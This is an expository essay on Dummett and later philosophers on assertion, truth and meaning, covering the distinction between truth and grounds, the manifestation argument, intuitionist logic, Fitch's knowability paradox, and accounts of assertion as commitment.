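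Dummett has a partial answer. The short sentences have the same content only as long as "correct" keeps its broad sense, in which an assertion made without grounds is incorrect. Tsohatzidis's speakers already have a narrower sense of the word, whereas Dummett was asking how speakers come to have one.

### Truth in every possible future

The second step of the New York argument was that the clause after "if" supposes the truth of the sentence in it. Dummett points out that one can give up this step and keep the link between truth and grounds. Every sentence about next week is true or false in each possible future consistent with present evidence, and "if", "or" and "not" work in the ordinary way within each of these futures. One can then call a sentence true outright only if it is true in all of them.

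Suppose the evidence leaves the woman with just two possible futures.

| | She is in New York and meets her friends | She is in Chicago | True outright? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I shall be in New York next week" | true | false | no |
| "I shall be in Chicago next week" | false | true | no |
| "I shall be in either New York or Chicago next week" | true | true | yes |
| "If I am in New York next week, I shall meet my friends" | true | true | yes |

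The sentences that count as true are the ones the evidence supports, and the clause after "if" is still about New York, not her intentions. It seems that nobody has to distinguish between a sentence being true and there being evidence for it.

The distinction still arises, because "present evidence" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a letter in the post orders the woman to New York, and nobody has read it. If all existing evidence counts, the letter already rules out Chicago, so "I shall be in New York next week" is true although nobody has grounds for saying it. If only evidence in people's possession counts, one must still ask whose. If the firm's secretary has opened the letter and bought the ticket, a colleague who merely guesses that the woman will be in New York says something true without being justified in saying it. To deny this, one would have to make truth depend on each speaker's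 own evidence, which Dummett regards as a kind of solipsism.

He adds that people expect a true statement to stay true. If the woman's firm intention to go were enough to rule out every future in which she stays at home, "I shall be in New York next week" would be true today but stop being true when the strike began. To avoid this, we have to allow for futures in which something stops her from going. But then the statement is not true outright, although her intention gives her good enough grounds for making it.

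Dummett concludes that we cannot avoid some distinction between the truth of a statement about the future and the present evidence for it. But the behaviour of "if" and "or" does not by itself settle how sharp that distinction should be, or show that each statement about next week is already true or already false. A philosopher who denies that there are any facts yet about next week can use the possible futures instead, and Dummett thinks the choice between the two accounts reflects a genuine disagreement about whether the future is real. Which side is right matters little for the narrower question about assertion, since Ben's fault differs from Cora's on either account.

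### Guesses, bets and double conditionals

People are sometimes allowed to assert things without grounds. Dummett lists hunches, answers to an invitation to guess, professions of faith, prophecies and bets. He calls these uses peripheral. They could not be the normal case, and speakers have to make clear when they are making an exception. If the man had asked Ben to guess whether the pharmacy was open, Ben would have broken no rule by answering without grounds, but his answer would still have been right if the pharmacy was open and wrong if it was shut.

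Dummett says that the first four practices encourage people to distinguish truth from grounds but do not always require it, whereas betting strictly requires a clean separation. A person who bets that the pharmacy is open wins if it is, whether they chose by inspecting the shop or by tossing a coin. Dummett also uses bets to explain content. We know what bet somebody has made if we know when they win and when they lose, and in the same way we know what somebody has asserted if we know when the assertion is correct.

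This makes his earlier position appear too strong. In the 1973 book, as *Dummett speaks* quotes it, he wrote that if a sentence could not occur inside longer ones, "no such distinction could be drawn" between its being true and the speaker's having a warrant for it. But people whose language had no "if" or "or" could still bet on "The pharmacy is open", and they would have to settle the bet afterwards. In 1991 he claims only that longer sentences are the main source of the distinction. He could still say that betting alone would not be enough, because people might know exactly when a bet on "The pharmacy is open" pays out and still judge assertions by the broader standard. They must also come to think of the bettor and the person who asserts the sentence as concerned with the same thing.

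If people want a notion of truth because sentences occur inside longer ones, they should have less use for it with sentences that rarely do. Dummett thinks conditionals bear this out. Philosophers know how to use "If an election is held, the Socialists will win", but they cannot agree on when it is true. This disagreement is surprising if understanding a sentence means knowing its truth condition. It doesn't help to say that the conditional is true if the Socialists will win if an election is held, because this puts one conditional inside the "if" clause of another, which people hardly ever do.

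They do so occasionally, and Dummett gives some admittedly forced examples. One goes roughly like this. A woman says that the pharmacy is not open. Her friend will say only that if it is open, the lights are on. The woman replies, "Well, if the lights are on if it's open, then it isn't open, because I happen to know the lights are off." Her reply is acceptable because she can back it with a purely logical argument from what her friend has said and a fact she knows independently. Dummett thinks that speakers judge all such double conditionals by asking whether the person who said one can produce the argument for it, much as they might ask whether someone who said "but" instead of "and" can point to a contrast.

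One could call a double conditional true whenever a suitable argument exists, whether or not the speaker can produce it. Dummett thinks this notion of truth would add nothing to the notion of justification, because double conditionals do not occur inside longer sentences, people have no use for calling them false, and nobody has hunches about them or bets on them.

Ordinary conditionals fall somewhere in between. A person can have a hunch that the Socialists will win if there is an election, or have faith that a friend who is offered a bribe will refuse it. The hunch is wrong only if the election takes place and the Socialists lose. But a bet that they will win if there is an election is not a bet on the truth of a conditional, because everybody usually gets their money back if no election takes place.

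The best support for Dummett's explanation is probably the striking match between how sentences occur and how sure people are about their truth. But his claim about double conditionals may be too strict. "If the alarm goes off if anyone opens that door, we'll have to use the window" sounds natural enough, and its speaker is unlikely to have a logical derivation in mind. Dummett could reply that a derivation is easy to supply, with premises about not setting off the alarm and there being no other way in. However, the rarity of such sentences can explain less if people use many of them comfortably.

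### Remarks without a point

The third fault has a different explanation. In a city stricken by plague, somebody says to Dummett, "Either you are going to contract cholera or you aren't." The speaker is telling him to stop worrying, since there is nothing he can do. Most people would say that the speaker conveys this but does not literally say it. But the literal statement is so empty that one may wonder why the remark should not count simply as an exhortation.

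Dummett's answer is that people reason according to general principles, and the ordinary principles entitle anyone to assert any sentence of the form "Either A or not A". Denying that the remark about cholera is a true statement would require an exception for sentences too obvious to be worth justifying. It is simpler to keep the principles and let hearers work out why someone would bother to say it, a kind of explanation that the philosopher Paul Grice had developed in detail. Dummett rejects two easier answers. One is that the sentence might have other uses, but people would draw the same distinction if it had none. The other is that the exhortation would be hard to work out from the words, but languages contain plenty of idioms.

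Pointlessness thus stays out of an assertion's content for the same sort of reason as groundlessness. That reason depends on how the sentence connects with other sentences, so a hearer could not find it by considering the one remark alone. Dummett's explanation here is more modest, however, because he appeals to the smoothest description of what people do, and a less smooth description would still be coherent.

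### What a proof adds

Dummett considers the separation between truth and grounds the deeper of the two, because it is connected with deductive reasoning. A valid argument must preserve whatever makes assertions correct, from its premises to its conclusion. But an argument is worth giving only if people can recognise that its premises are true without having already recognised that its conclusion is. If truth consisted simply in people's having recognised it, no proof could ever establish anything that people had not already recognised.

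Dummett's example is Euler's proof that anyone who crosses every bridge at Königsberg on a single journey must cross at least one of them twice. Suppose a watcher on each bridge saw the same walker cross during the day and then went home, so that none of them saw a second crossing. The proof shows that if they had stayed and kept a full record, they would have seen him cross some bridge again. Unlike a mathematician, who can repeat a construction at any time, the watchers can't observe the same walk again. People still accept as true that the walker crossed some bridge twice, although nobody established this by observation and nobody now can.

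This separates truth from direct grounds but not from grounds of every kind, since Euler's proof is a reason for accepting the conclusion. Dummett considers a sceptic who says that people have merely invented a property called truth, and that all anyone knows about it is that statements have it when people establish them by observation and that valid arguments preserve it. Dummett replies that people already think of an observation as finding out how things are, whether or not anyone observes them. On this view, there was a fact about the walker's route even if nobody was watching.

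That reply comes close to realism, the view that statements can be true or false independently of anyone's means of finding out, which Dummett opposed for much of his career. Hinzen finds Dummett's insistence on the notion of truth "really a puzzling feature of his position" because it seems to commit him to realism. Hinzen suggests that one might speak of truth in two ways. The truth of a judgement would depend on the evidence available to the person making it, while propositions would be true or false in the realist's sense. This would accommodate both Ben and Cora, but it would concede to the realist the notion of truth that Dummett hoped to do without.

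## Truth conditions against verification conditions: 1976 to the present

Dummett hoped to do without the realist's notion of truth because he doubted that people could learn it from one another or show one another that they had it. His doubt concerns what someone knows when they understand a sentence. This could be the sentence's truth condition or, on the rival account, its verification condition, which is what would entitle a speaker to accept the sentence as established.

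The choice between the accounts hardly matters for "The pharmacy is open", since anyone who knows what it is for a shop to be open also knows how to find out. The accounts differ over sentences that nobody can settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that there was an even number of cats in London at noon on 12 June 1586. On the first account, a person who understands this sentence knows that it is true if the cats could have been paired with none left over and false otherwise, even though nobody counted them. On the second account, the person knows only what it would have been to count the cats, and perhaps what sort of record might bear on the matter.

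Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. Dummett treated accepting bivalence for statements about a subject as the mark of realism about that subject. A realist about the past holds that the sentence about the cats is true or false, although nobody will ever find out which. Dummett's anti-realist says that nobody is entitled to assume it is one or the other, which is different from saying that it is neither.

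### Which notion of truth?

Scruton and Wright debated these ideas in *Truth Conditions and Criteria* (1976), a symposium chaired by P. F. Strawson. Scruton divides realism into the thesis that truth conditions give sentences their meaning and the thesis that something no one could possibly verify can make a sentence true or false. Scientific laws show why realists want the second thesis. A law covers infinitely many cases, but people can test only a sample of them. The realist holds that people recognise these cases as tests of the law because they already grasp what it would be for the law to hold without exception.

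A verificationist might reject both theses, and say that sentences have truth conditions as well as assertion conditions, but that only the latter fix meaning. Scruton finds this awkward, because a speaker could then judge a sentence fit to assert while having no idea whether it was true, yet to think a sentence fit to assert is surely to think it true. He thinks verificationists do better to accept the first thesis and reject only the second. Dummett came to see the dispute in much the same way, as one over which notion of truth is admissible. In the preface to *Truth and Other Enigmas*, his 1978 collection of papers, he wrote that any theory of meaning can speak of truth conditions if it construes "true" suitably.

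The choice affects logic. If "true" means "established", then "not p" is not always true when "p" is not true. For example, nobody has established that the number of cats was even, but that does not establish that it was odd. Scruton expects a thorough verificationist to rework "not", then "all" and "some", and to end up with intuitionist logic.

Scruton doubts that the verificationist approach could work outside mathematics. Verificationists hope to explain talk of infinitely many things by starting with small collections that anyone can check, as in "All the men in this room are over six feet tall". But to check even this, a person has to pick out the men from their surroundings. Scruton argues that this requires relying on general laws about how men and other things behave, which is the kind of generality verificationists were trying to explain.

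### The manifestation argument

Dummett's main reason for restricting the notion of truth comes from Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. Shahmir and HosseinKhani (2018), in *The Manifestation Challenge*, trace the argument through Dummett's and Wright's writings. With its assumptions spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand a sentence is to know its truth condition.
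2. Some sentences have truth conditions that could hold without anyone's being able to tell.
3. Whatever a speaker knows in understanding a sentence, they must be able to show in their use of it.
4. In using sentences, speakers respond to circumstances that they can recognise.
5. Such responses cannot show that a speaker knows of a condition beyond recognition.
6. So premises 1 and 2 are not both true.

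The third premise is meant to keep meaning public. If understanding could include something that never showed in use, two people might seem to agree all their lives while meaning different things, and neither could ever discover it.

An example of Wright's supports the fifth. Someone who understands "That is salty" has many abilities, such as drawing inferences from the sentence and citing evidence for it. They can also taste a sample and tell whether the sentence is true. Wright regards this last ability as the core of their understanding, because it is an ability to recognise the truth condition itself, and other people can observe it. A speaker who understands the sentence about the cats has plenty of abilities of the first sort, such as inferring that the number of cats was not 7,001, but none that corresponds to tasting the sample.

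Dummett thought the argument refuted realism about meaning. Shahmir and HosseinKhani explain that Wright treats it as a challenge, which realists might still meet by describing a suitable ability.

Strawson thought he could answer the argument by denying its fifth premise. Wright (1979) quotes his reply at length in *Strawson on Anti-Realism*. Strawson says that speakers respond to recognisable situations. Some situations settle whether a sentence is true, others give better or worse evidence, and others show that no evidence will ever turn up. In the last case the right response is of the form "We shall never know whether there was an even number or not". Strawson holds that a conception of something out of reach may govern all these responses, and he accuses Wright of assuming without argument that it cannot.

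Wright replies that he was asking what in people's use of such sentences shows that they know more than what counts for and against them, not whether people have a use for them. A second speaker might know what evidence counts for and against the sentence about the cats, and for and against longer sentences that contain it, but nothing else about it. Wright asks what Strawson's speaker could do that this one could not.

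The question is fair, but it may be more of a problem for Wright than it seems. The second speaker has to use "if" and "or" as other people do, and Dummett's New York example suggests that anyone who does so already distinguishes the truth of a sentence from the grounds for it. It is then unclear whether Wright has described a different speaker or only redescribed Strawson's. Wright leaves room for the view that grasping a truth condition just consists in having these skills. On that view, realists are wrong only in thinking that the grasp comes first and guides the skills.

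Strawson also objected that anti-realists can no longer explain what a person who says "John is in pain" is asserting if they hold that the sentence has no truth condition, or has one that is no part of its meaning. Gareth Evans put a similar point to Wright in discussion. A teacher might tell a learner only that it is right to assert "John is in pain" when John writhes and groans, that it is right to deny it when he is happily playing cards, and that neither is a guarantee. The learner could fairly protest that they know when to say the sentence but not what they are saying.

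Wright replies that this learner does not yet know enough, because they must also know what would overturn each of these judgements, such as the discovery that John was only pretending. If they knew this for every situation that justifies asserting or denying the sentence, it would be baffling to insist that they did not know what the sentence asserts. He adds that realists must also explain what makes an utterance a claim that a certain truth condition holds. Saying that the speaker makes such a claim only labels what the speaker does.

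Strawson also argued that, on the verification account, the meaning of a sentence changes as time passes. "Lord Anglesey had his leg shot off at Wellington's side" would mean one thing to Anglesey's valet, who could remember the event, and another to people who have only documents. Wright's answer seems adequate. The truth conditions of a past-tense sentence also depend on when somebody says it, and nobody calls such sentences ambiguous for that reason. Understanding the past tense may include knowing how the available grounds change as events recede.

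John McDowell gave a simpler reply in 1981. He says it is a platitude that what a speaker asserts with a sentence is a condition under which the sentence is true. Competent speakers can therefore show that they know the truth condition of the sentence about the cats by using it to assert that there was an even number of cats, even if they can't tell whether there was. Wright accepts the platitude but thinks it proves too little, since anti-realists can also accept it on their own notion of truth. In his view, McDowell has found a condition that nobody has a procedure for settling, and has assumed without argument that it could hold without anyone being able to detect it.

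Shahmir and HosseinKhani take McDowell's side. They argue that nobody expects ordinary speakers to have a view about whether a sentence can be true when no evidence for it is available, so it is unreasonable to demand an ability that shows they have one. This seems right about speakers. But Wright is challenging philosophers who say that sentences have truth conditions that can be met without such evidence, and speakers' lack of a view does not help those philosophers.

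Rosenkranz (1999), in *Objectivity and Realism*, points out that the anti-realist makes the bolder claim, that people can in principle recognise the truth or falsity of every thought they can have. The realist merely declines to make that claim. Speakers show that they distinguish the truth of some thoughts from whatever currently entitles them to assert those thoughts. Rosenkranz argues that once we have identified the patterns of use that show this, we have no reason to believe that people can in principle recognise every truth. If so, the manifestation argument gives realists something to explain but does not show that they are wrong.

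### Meaning as proof

Verification conditions work best in mathematics, where a proof can settle a matter for good. Around 1930 the Dutch mathematician Arend Heyting worked out the intuitionists' idea that a true statement is one with a proof, by saying what would prove statements of each kind. The usual account of compound statements is this:

- A proof of "A and B" is a proof of A together with a proof of B.
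- A proof of "A or B" is a proof of A or a proof of B.
- A proof of "If A, then B" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of B.
- A proof of "not A" is a method for turning any proof of A into a proof of an absurdity.
- A proof of "There is a number with property F" is a particular number together with a proof that it has F.

Sundholm (1994), in *Vestiges of Realism*, works through "It is not the case that both A and not A". A proof of "A and not A" would pair a proof of A with a method for turning proofs of A into an absurdity. Applying the method to the proof would produce an absurdity. So there is a method for turning any proof of "A and not A" into an absurdity, and this method is a proof of the original statement. Finding it doesn't require first finding a proof of "A and not A", and no such proof exists.

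An intuitionist does not accept "A or not A" in general, because a proof of it has to be a proof of A or a proof of not A. This affects what counts as proving that something exists. A well-known argument that there are irrational numbers a and b such that a to the power b is rational starts with √2 to the power √2. If that number is rational, then a and b can both be √2. If it is irrational, then a can be that number and b can be √2, since raising it to the power √2 gives 2. One of these pairs must work, but the argument does not establish which. An intuitionist will not accept it, because it assumes that √2 to the power √2 is either rational or irrational without proving either. They will accept a different argument, which takes a as √2 and b as the base-2 logarithm of 9, because √2 raised to that power is 3.

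The rule for "not" also complicates Dummett's test for realism. An intuitionist who rejects "A or not A" as a general law still cannot allow that there might be no way to prove or disprove A, because showing that nobody could prove A would disprove it. In *Dummett and Revisionism* (1981), Wright therefore doubts that accepting bivalence for undecided statements commits a person to truths that nobody could verify.

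Mathematicians seldom give proofs that follow these rules step by step. A proof that ends with the step the rule prescribes is called canonical. Mathematicians usually give a demonstration instead, which shows how to get a canonical proof. For example, anybody may assert that a particular thousand-digit number is either prime or composite, because testing every possible divisor would settle which, even though nobody is going to do it. Like the woman bound for New York or Chicago, a mathematician who asserts this has grounds for the whole statement but not for either half.

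Is one half of the mathematician's statement already true? If a statement is true only when somebody has proved it, then neither half is, and an "or" statement can be true when neither half is. One can avoid this by saying that the existence of a proof is enough for truth, whether or not anyone has found it. The Swedish logician Dag Prawitz took this view. Dummett's reply to him, which Sundholm quotes, is that it leads straight back to realism:

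1. Suppose that a statement is true if a proof of it exists, found or unfound.
2. Then it seems that the statement is false if no such proof exists.
3. But if proofs exist whether or not people find them, a proof of the statement either exists or does not.
4. So every statement is either true or false.

Sundholm thinks that only a convinced realist need accept the third step. He prefers an answer Dummett himself gave in 1977. On that answer, only proving a statement makes it true that we can prove it, and only finding a mathematical obstacle makes it false that we can. If neither has happened, no other fact settles whether we can prove it.

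But people want to say that a theorem was true before anyone proved it. Sundholm's example is Waring's conjecture, which says that for squares, cubes and each higher power, some fixed number of them is enough to add up to any whole number. David Hilbert proved it in the first decade of the twentieth century. Sundholm follows the logician Per Martin-Löf in calling a statement actually true once somebody has a proof of it, and potentially true if a proof is really possible. Waring's conjecture became actually true when Hilbert proved it, but it did not become potentially true at any particular time.

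In a reply printed with Sundholm's paper, Dummett objects that he cannot tell what a really possible proof is. There are no unbuilt houses, he says, yet there are supposed to be proofs that nobody has constructed. He has a point. We can explain the possibility of a proof about the thousand-digit number by pointing to a procedure that people already have. But before Hilbert there was no such procedure for Waring's conjecture, and calling its truth potential does not explain what that truth consisted in.

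Dummett suggests that constructivists, the mathematicians who accept only proofs of this kind, can explain mathematical assertion without appealing to proofs nobody has found. In mathematics they need no notion of truth beyond that of a warrant for asserting something. To assert a mathematical statement would then be to claim only that one has a means of proving it. This option is coherent but has a drawback. If a mathematician asserts a theorem on a hunch, ten years before anyone proves it, most people would say that she should not have asserted it but was right. A constructivist who takes Dummett's option can agree that she should not have asserted it, but has no obvious way of saying that she was right at the time.

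Dummett does not recommend this option elsewhere. He thinks that even someone who extends the constructivist's approach to the rest of reality will need a concept of truth, and with it a vestige of realism.

### Truths that nobody knows

Deduction can establish truths that nobody observed. Euler's proof shows that a walker who crossed every bridge in Königsberg must have crossed at least one of them twice, though none of the watchers saw it. An anti-realist who wants to accept such proofs has to count as true at least what people could have verified if they had been suitably placed.

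Once anti-realists allow this, they have trouble setting a limit. Londoners in 1586 could have counted the cats if enough people had helped and the cats had stayed in place. If the result they would have got was already settled, the sentence about the cats is true or false after all. Strawson had asked whose capacities matter and what it means to be able to verify something "in principle", and anti-realists have found these questions hard to answer.

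The natural principle for them is that people can know every truth, in some sense of "can". Frederic Fitch published a proof in 1963 that appears to wreck it. An anonymous referee had sent him the argument in 1945, and sixty years later scholars discovered that the referee was the logician Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002) gives the proof in symbols. In words, with "knows" meaning that somebody knows at some time, it goes like this:

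1. Suppose that for every truth, it is possible that somebody knows it.
2. Suppose also that there is a truth that nobody ever knows. Call it p.
3. Then it is true that p and nobody ever knows that p.
4. By step 1, it is possible that somebody knows this whole statement: that p and nobody ever knows that p.
5. Anyone who knew it would know both halves, and so would know that p.
6. They would also know that nobody ever knows that p. People can know only what is true, so nobody would ever know that p.
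7. Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so it is impossible that anybody knows the whole statement.
8. That contradicts step 4. So if step 1 is right, step 2 is wrong, and there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
9. Hence somebody, at some time, knows every truth.

"Every truth" in the last step means each truth individually, so different people may know different ones. The conclusion is absurd, because the number of London cats was presumably either even or odd, and nobody has ever known which.

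Timothy Williamson suggested in 1982 that anti-realists could treat the proof as a reason to adopt intuitionist logic. The first eight steps are valid in that logic, but the ninth does not follow. From "There is no truth that nobody knows" an intuitionist can infer only that if p, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows that p. Inferring that somebody knows that p would require cancelling a double negation, which intuitionists do not allow in general. They can therefore consistently deny both that every truth is known and that some truth is unknown.

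The intuitionist conclusion still causes a problem in the example of the cats. It implies that if nobody ever knows that p, then not p. Nobody will ever know whether the number of cats was even. It follows that the number was not even, because nobody ever knows that it was, and also that it was not the case that it was not even, because nobody ever knows that it was not. This is a contradiction in intuitionist logic too. Philip Percival used an argument of this form in 1990 to show that these anti-realists must deny that there are any undecided statements. They cannot, for example, accept Strawson's "We shall never know whether there was an even number or not" in its plain sense. They can say instead that not every statement gets settled, which is weaker in their logic. Jonathan Kvanvig has complained that nobody has explained why this should replace what people ordinarily mean. Late in life,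 Dummett welcomed the intuitionist consequences as the best expression of his view.

Others have changed the principle. Dorothy Edgington proposed in 1985 that if something is actually so, then in some possible situation somebody knows that it is so in the actual one. For example, there might have been a person who knew that the number of cats in our situation was even and that nobody in our situation ever knew it. This is not contradictory, because the knower belongs to a different situation. Williamson objected that such a person could hardly have a thought about precisely our situation, since nothing connects them with it and their word "actual" would refer to their own. Edgington replied that the two situations may share a history up to a point. That helps with some truths, but an anti-realist who relies on it has to hope that every unknown truth has a possible knower whose situation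 is connected to ours in this way.

Neil Tennant restricts the principle instead. He applies it only to statements that a person could know without contradiction, which excludes "p and nobody ever knows that p". Dummett proposed in 2001 to apply it only to basic statements, those without words like "and" and "not". Critics have called Tennant's restriction ad hoc. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno also gave an argument against the principle that his restriction does not block. They read the principle as saying that a statement of the permitted kind is true if and only if it is possible to know it, and they assume that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Suppose again that p is a truth nobody ever knows. It is possible to know p, so it is possible to know that somebody knows p. By the principle, somebody does know p, which contradicts the supposition. Anti-realists can resist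 this argument, because people often seem to know things without knowing that they know them.

Tennant has a good reply to the charge that his restriction is ad hoc. The truths in Fitch's proof are unknowable for purely logical reasons, but realists and anti-realists were arguing about a different sort of case. Supposing that somebody knows there was an even number of cats in London leads to no contradiction. Fitch's proof refutes the simple claim that people can know every truth, but it leaves open whether a sentence like the one about the cats can be true when nobody is able to find out.

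### Puddles

An anti-realist's other option is to leave truth out and explain meaning by assertibility conditions, the circumstances that justify asserting a sentence. These circumstances can fall short of verifying the sentence, as most everyday evidence does. The Italian philosopher Paolo Casalegno argued in 2002 that this is fatal to the approach. Wright (2012), in *Meaning and Assertibility*, reconstructs Casalegno's argument and replies to it.

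John leaves the house, sees puddles in the street and says, "It has been raining." Later he learns that there was no rain and that somebody washed the street in the night. Like Cora with the notice on the pharmacy door, John was wrong but had good grounds. He has to withdraw what he said, but he was entitled to say it because the puddles were there. If he had learned instead that his eyes had deceived him and there were no puddles, the circumstance that was supposed to justify his assertion would never have existed.

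Puddles would be an assertibility condition for "It has been raining" if a speaker accepted that the sentence is fit to assert whenever there are puddles. No sensible speaker accepts this, because they know that street-washing also leaves puddles. Some further discovery could undermine any other evidence too. So sentences of this kind seem to have no assertibility conditions.

Casalegno thinks the obvious repair, saying that puddles justify the sentence "in appropriate circumstances", fails because nobody could say what these circumstances are. The police may have used water cannon, an aqueduct may be leaking, or an aeroplane may have dropped water. Perhaps John sat at the window all night with toothache and saw no rain. The only general description Casalegno can think of is that there must be no equally good explanation of the puddles on which it has not rained, and no equally strong evidence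 that it has not rained. Because this description uses the words "it has not rained", a speaker would have to understand the negation of the sentence before understanding the sentence, and would have to learn "not" afresh for each sentence, which is absurd.

Wright rejects this last step. A theory of meaning has to describe what people know when they understand a sentence, but it need not be able to teach a beginner that knowledge, so it may use the negation freely. Ian Rumfitt had already argued in 2000 that people need to grasp separately when to assert a sentence and when to deny it. Wright's criticism seems correct, but he does not think it saves assertibility conditions, because the list of exceptions is still endless. He had said in 1979 that someone who understands "John is in pain" knows everything that would overturn the evidence for it, but Casalegno's list suggests that nobody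 could write such knowledge down.

Wright traces the trouble to the way evidence depends on other beliefs. Last night's forecast, the sound of rain in the dark or a fresh smell in the morning can each justify "It has been raining", but only given suitable background beliefs. A theory of the kind Dummett wanted would have to derive all these combinations of evidence and background belief from the meanings of "it", "has", "been" and "raining". Wright says nobody has ever had the slightest idea how to do this. He finds it more plausible that the sentence gets its content from its words, and that this content determines what counts as evidence for it.

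He also worries about the notion of assertibility itself. Asserting is an act, and whether information justifies an act depends on the agent's aim. John's information might justify a lie or a joke as well as a sincere report. It justifies saying "It has been raining", in the intended sense, only if we assume that he aims to say what is true. Dummett had held that assertion has this aim since 1959, when he compared truth with winning a game. But a theorist who uses this aim to explain assertibility has already used the idea of the sentence's being true. The theorist could instead say that a sentence is assertible when a person would be justified in believing what it says. This assumes that the sentence already says something, and assertibility conditions were supposed to explain that.

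Wright thinks the defenders of assertibility conditions lost the debate that Dummett began. He had been among the philosophers most sympathetic to them, but by 1983 he was proposing that anti-realists work with a restricted notion of truth and stop explaining meaning by assertibility. He does not conclude that realists were right. If a sentence's content determines what counts as evidence for it, that content may well be a truth condition, but whether the condition could hold when nobody is able to find out is a separate question.

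## Whether asserting something claims that its truth condition holds: 1983 to 2024

Even if the content of "The pharmacy is open" is a truth condition, Wright's question to the realists remains: what makes an utterance a claim that this condition holds? The question is hard to answer partly because it is ambiguous. A philosopher who says that Ada claims that the truth condition of her sentence holds might mean any of these things:

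- Ada asserts that the sentence "The pharmacy is open" is true.
- Ada asserts that the pharmacy is open, and we identify what she asserts by saying how things must be for her sentence to be true.
- Ada makes herself responsible for its being true that the pharmacy is open.

The two views about what she asserts cannot both be right. The view about responsibility concerns the act of asserting, so a philosopher could combine it with either of the other two.

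### A conference in Brescia

Dummett denies that speakers assert their sentences to be true. His example is "A conference on semantics is taking place in Brescia". Someone who asserts this is talking about a conference, but someone who calls the sentence true is talking about a sentence, and Dummett holds that these are different assertions. He compares this with the difference between knowing the fact that a sentence states and knowing only that the sentence is true. A hotelier who speaks no English might learn from a trustworthy guest that the English sentence is true, and pass this on, without knowing or telling anyone anything about a conference.

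English speakers can easily miss the difference, because anyone in a position to assert "The pharmacy is open" is normally also in a position to assert that this sentence is true. But a conditional shows the difference, as it did with Dummett's earlier pairs. If "open" had meant what "shut" means, the sentence "The pharmacy is open" would have been false that evening, but the pharmacy would still have been open.

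The view also leads to a regress. If asserting anything consists in asserting that some sentence is true, then Ada asserts that the pharmacy is open by asserting that "The pharmacy is open" is true. But this is an assertion too, so she must make it by asserting that "'The pharmacy is open' is true" is true, and so on without end. The regress is a problem because, on this view, she can make each assertion only by making the next. An endless series of truths that merely followed from what she said would be harmless.

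Frege held that "it is true that" adds nothing to a thought. If he was right, saying that Ada asserts the truth of the thought, rather than of the sentence, is just another way of saying that she asserts that the pharmacy is open.

Dummett's comparison with bets shows how a truth condition can determine what Ada asserts without being a second thing she asserts. The condition for winning determines which bet a person has placed, but someone who bets that the pharmacy is open has not placed a second bet that they will win. Dummett wants to explain the contents of questions and commands in a similar way.

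McKinnon (2012), in *Reasonable Assertions*, uses bets to make a different point, that whether someone should have placed a bet does not depend on whether they win it. If someone stakes £10 at even odds on something that is 70 per cent likely on their evidence, they will gain £4 on average (0.7 × £10 − 0.3 × £10), so the bet is sensible even if it loses. Cora's assertion resembles a sensible bet that lost, and Ben's a foolish one that won. McKinnon concludes that truth is the goal of asserting and not its norm, and that nobody deserves criticism merely for saying something false. Dummett's use of the comparison does not commit him to this. It does follow that a truth condition could determine the content of an assertion even if some other standard determined whether the speaker should have made it.

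The comparison also leaves out what a speaker takes on by asserting a sentence. Someone could know the truth condition of every sentence without knowing this, just as a person could know exactly when each side wins a bet without knowing that the loser has to pay.

### Answering for what one says

According to Peirce, "to assert a proposition is to make oneself responsible for its truth". He compared asserting something with signing a contract or taking a binding oath. A speaker whose assertion is untrue is liable to the penalties of the "social law" unless they have a good enough excuse. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) points out that no code specifies these penalties. Usually the speaker loses some of their reputation as a source of information. On Peirce's view, Cora is liable for sending the man to a locked door, though the notice she read gives her an excuse, and Ben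 is not liable if the pharmacy is open.

In 1983, the American philosopher Robert Brandom described a different burden. On his account, someone who asserts something undertakes to show, if challenged, that they were entitled to assert it. They also license others to repeat it and to refer challengers to the original speaker. Cora can meet this burden by mentioning the notice, but Ben cannot meet it. So "commitment" can mean answering for the truth of what one said, as in Peirce, or for one's grounds, as in Brandom, and the two meanings lead to different judgments of Ben and Cora.

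Marsili thinks that people who assert something are open to blame if it is false and have to defend it if challenged, and gives examples in which people have only one of these responsibilities. At a dinner with colleagues, a man says of two absent people, "I bet that they are in bed together right at this moment." He knows that he never invited one of them and that he asked the other to stay late at work. If somebody asks how he knows, he can reply that it was only a guess, but his colleagues may still blame him for suggesting something false. Someone who agrees to argue, in the manner of Jonathan Swift, that it is commendable to eat children has to defend each claim when challenged, but nobody is entitled to blame them for saying something false.

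In *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory*, Ball objects to both parts of Brandom's account. Suppose a woman says that there is a goldfinch in the yard and, when challenged, adds that she can see it. If somebody challenges that too, she may have nothing more to add, though she was plainly entitled to say it. Ball also doubts the licence to repeat, since a person who believes a liar and passes the lie on tells others something false. Ball thinks that this person has an excuse but was not entitled to say it, because only someone who has done something wrong needs an excuse. An interpreter who translates the lie, by contrast, has asserted nothing.

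Brandom had allowed for some of this. He held that only speakers entitled to their assertions can pass that entitlement on, and that some challenges are out of place. The limit on challenges seems enough to deal with the goldfinch, since "I can see it" is an answer, and anyone who keeps asking may be the unreasonable one. The condition on entitlement helps less with the liar's victim. If the victim has no licence to repeat what they heard, they can at most explain how they came to say it.

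### Telling Kurt that dogs bark

In *Meaning and Speech Acts*, Rumfitt (2024) makes the idea of responsibility more definite in an account of telling developed against Strawson. In a 1969 lecture, Strawson described communication in terms of a speaker's intentions. On the account Rumfitt draws from the lecture, a speaker tells somebody that p by intending them to come to believe that the speaker believes that p, partly because they recognise that intention.

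Rumfitt's counterexample concerns the Birmingham Six, Irishmen wrongly convicted of bombing two pubs in 1974. Two of them had tested positive on what the police thought was proof of contact with explosives, though they had handled laminated playing cards. Suppose that one suspect says under interrogation, "I played no part in planting the bombs." He can see no chance that the police will believe him, or even think he is sincere. People cannot intend what they see no chance of achieving, so he lacks the intention that Strawson requires. But he has certainly told the police that he played no part, and he could truthfully say at his trial that he had protested his innocence.

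According to Rumfitt, the suspect offered the police his assurance that what he said was true, even though they rejected it. On this account, to tell someone something is to make oneself responsible to them for its truth by offering such an assurance. Telling is therefore narrower than asserting. A lecturer who takes a student through a proof asserts the theorem at the end but does not tell it to her in this sense, because the proof is meant to let her accept the theorem without relying on the lecturer's word.

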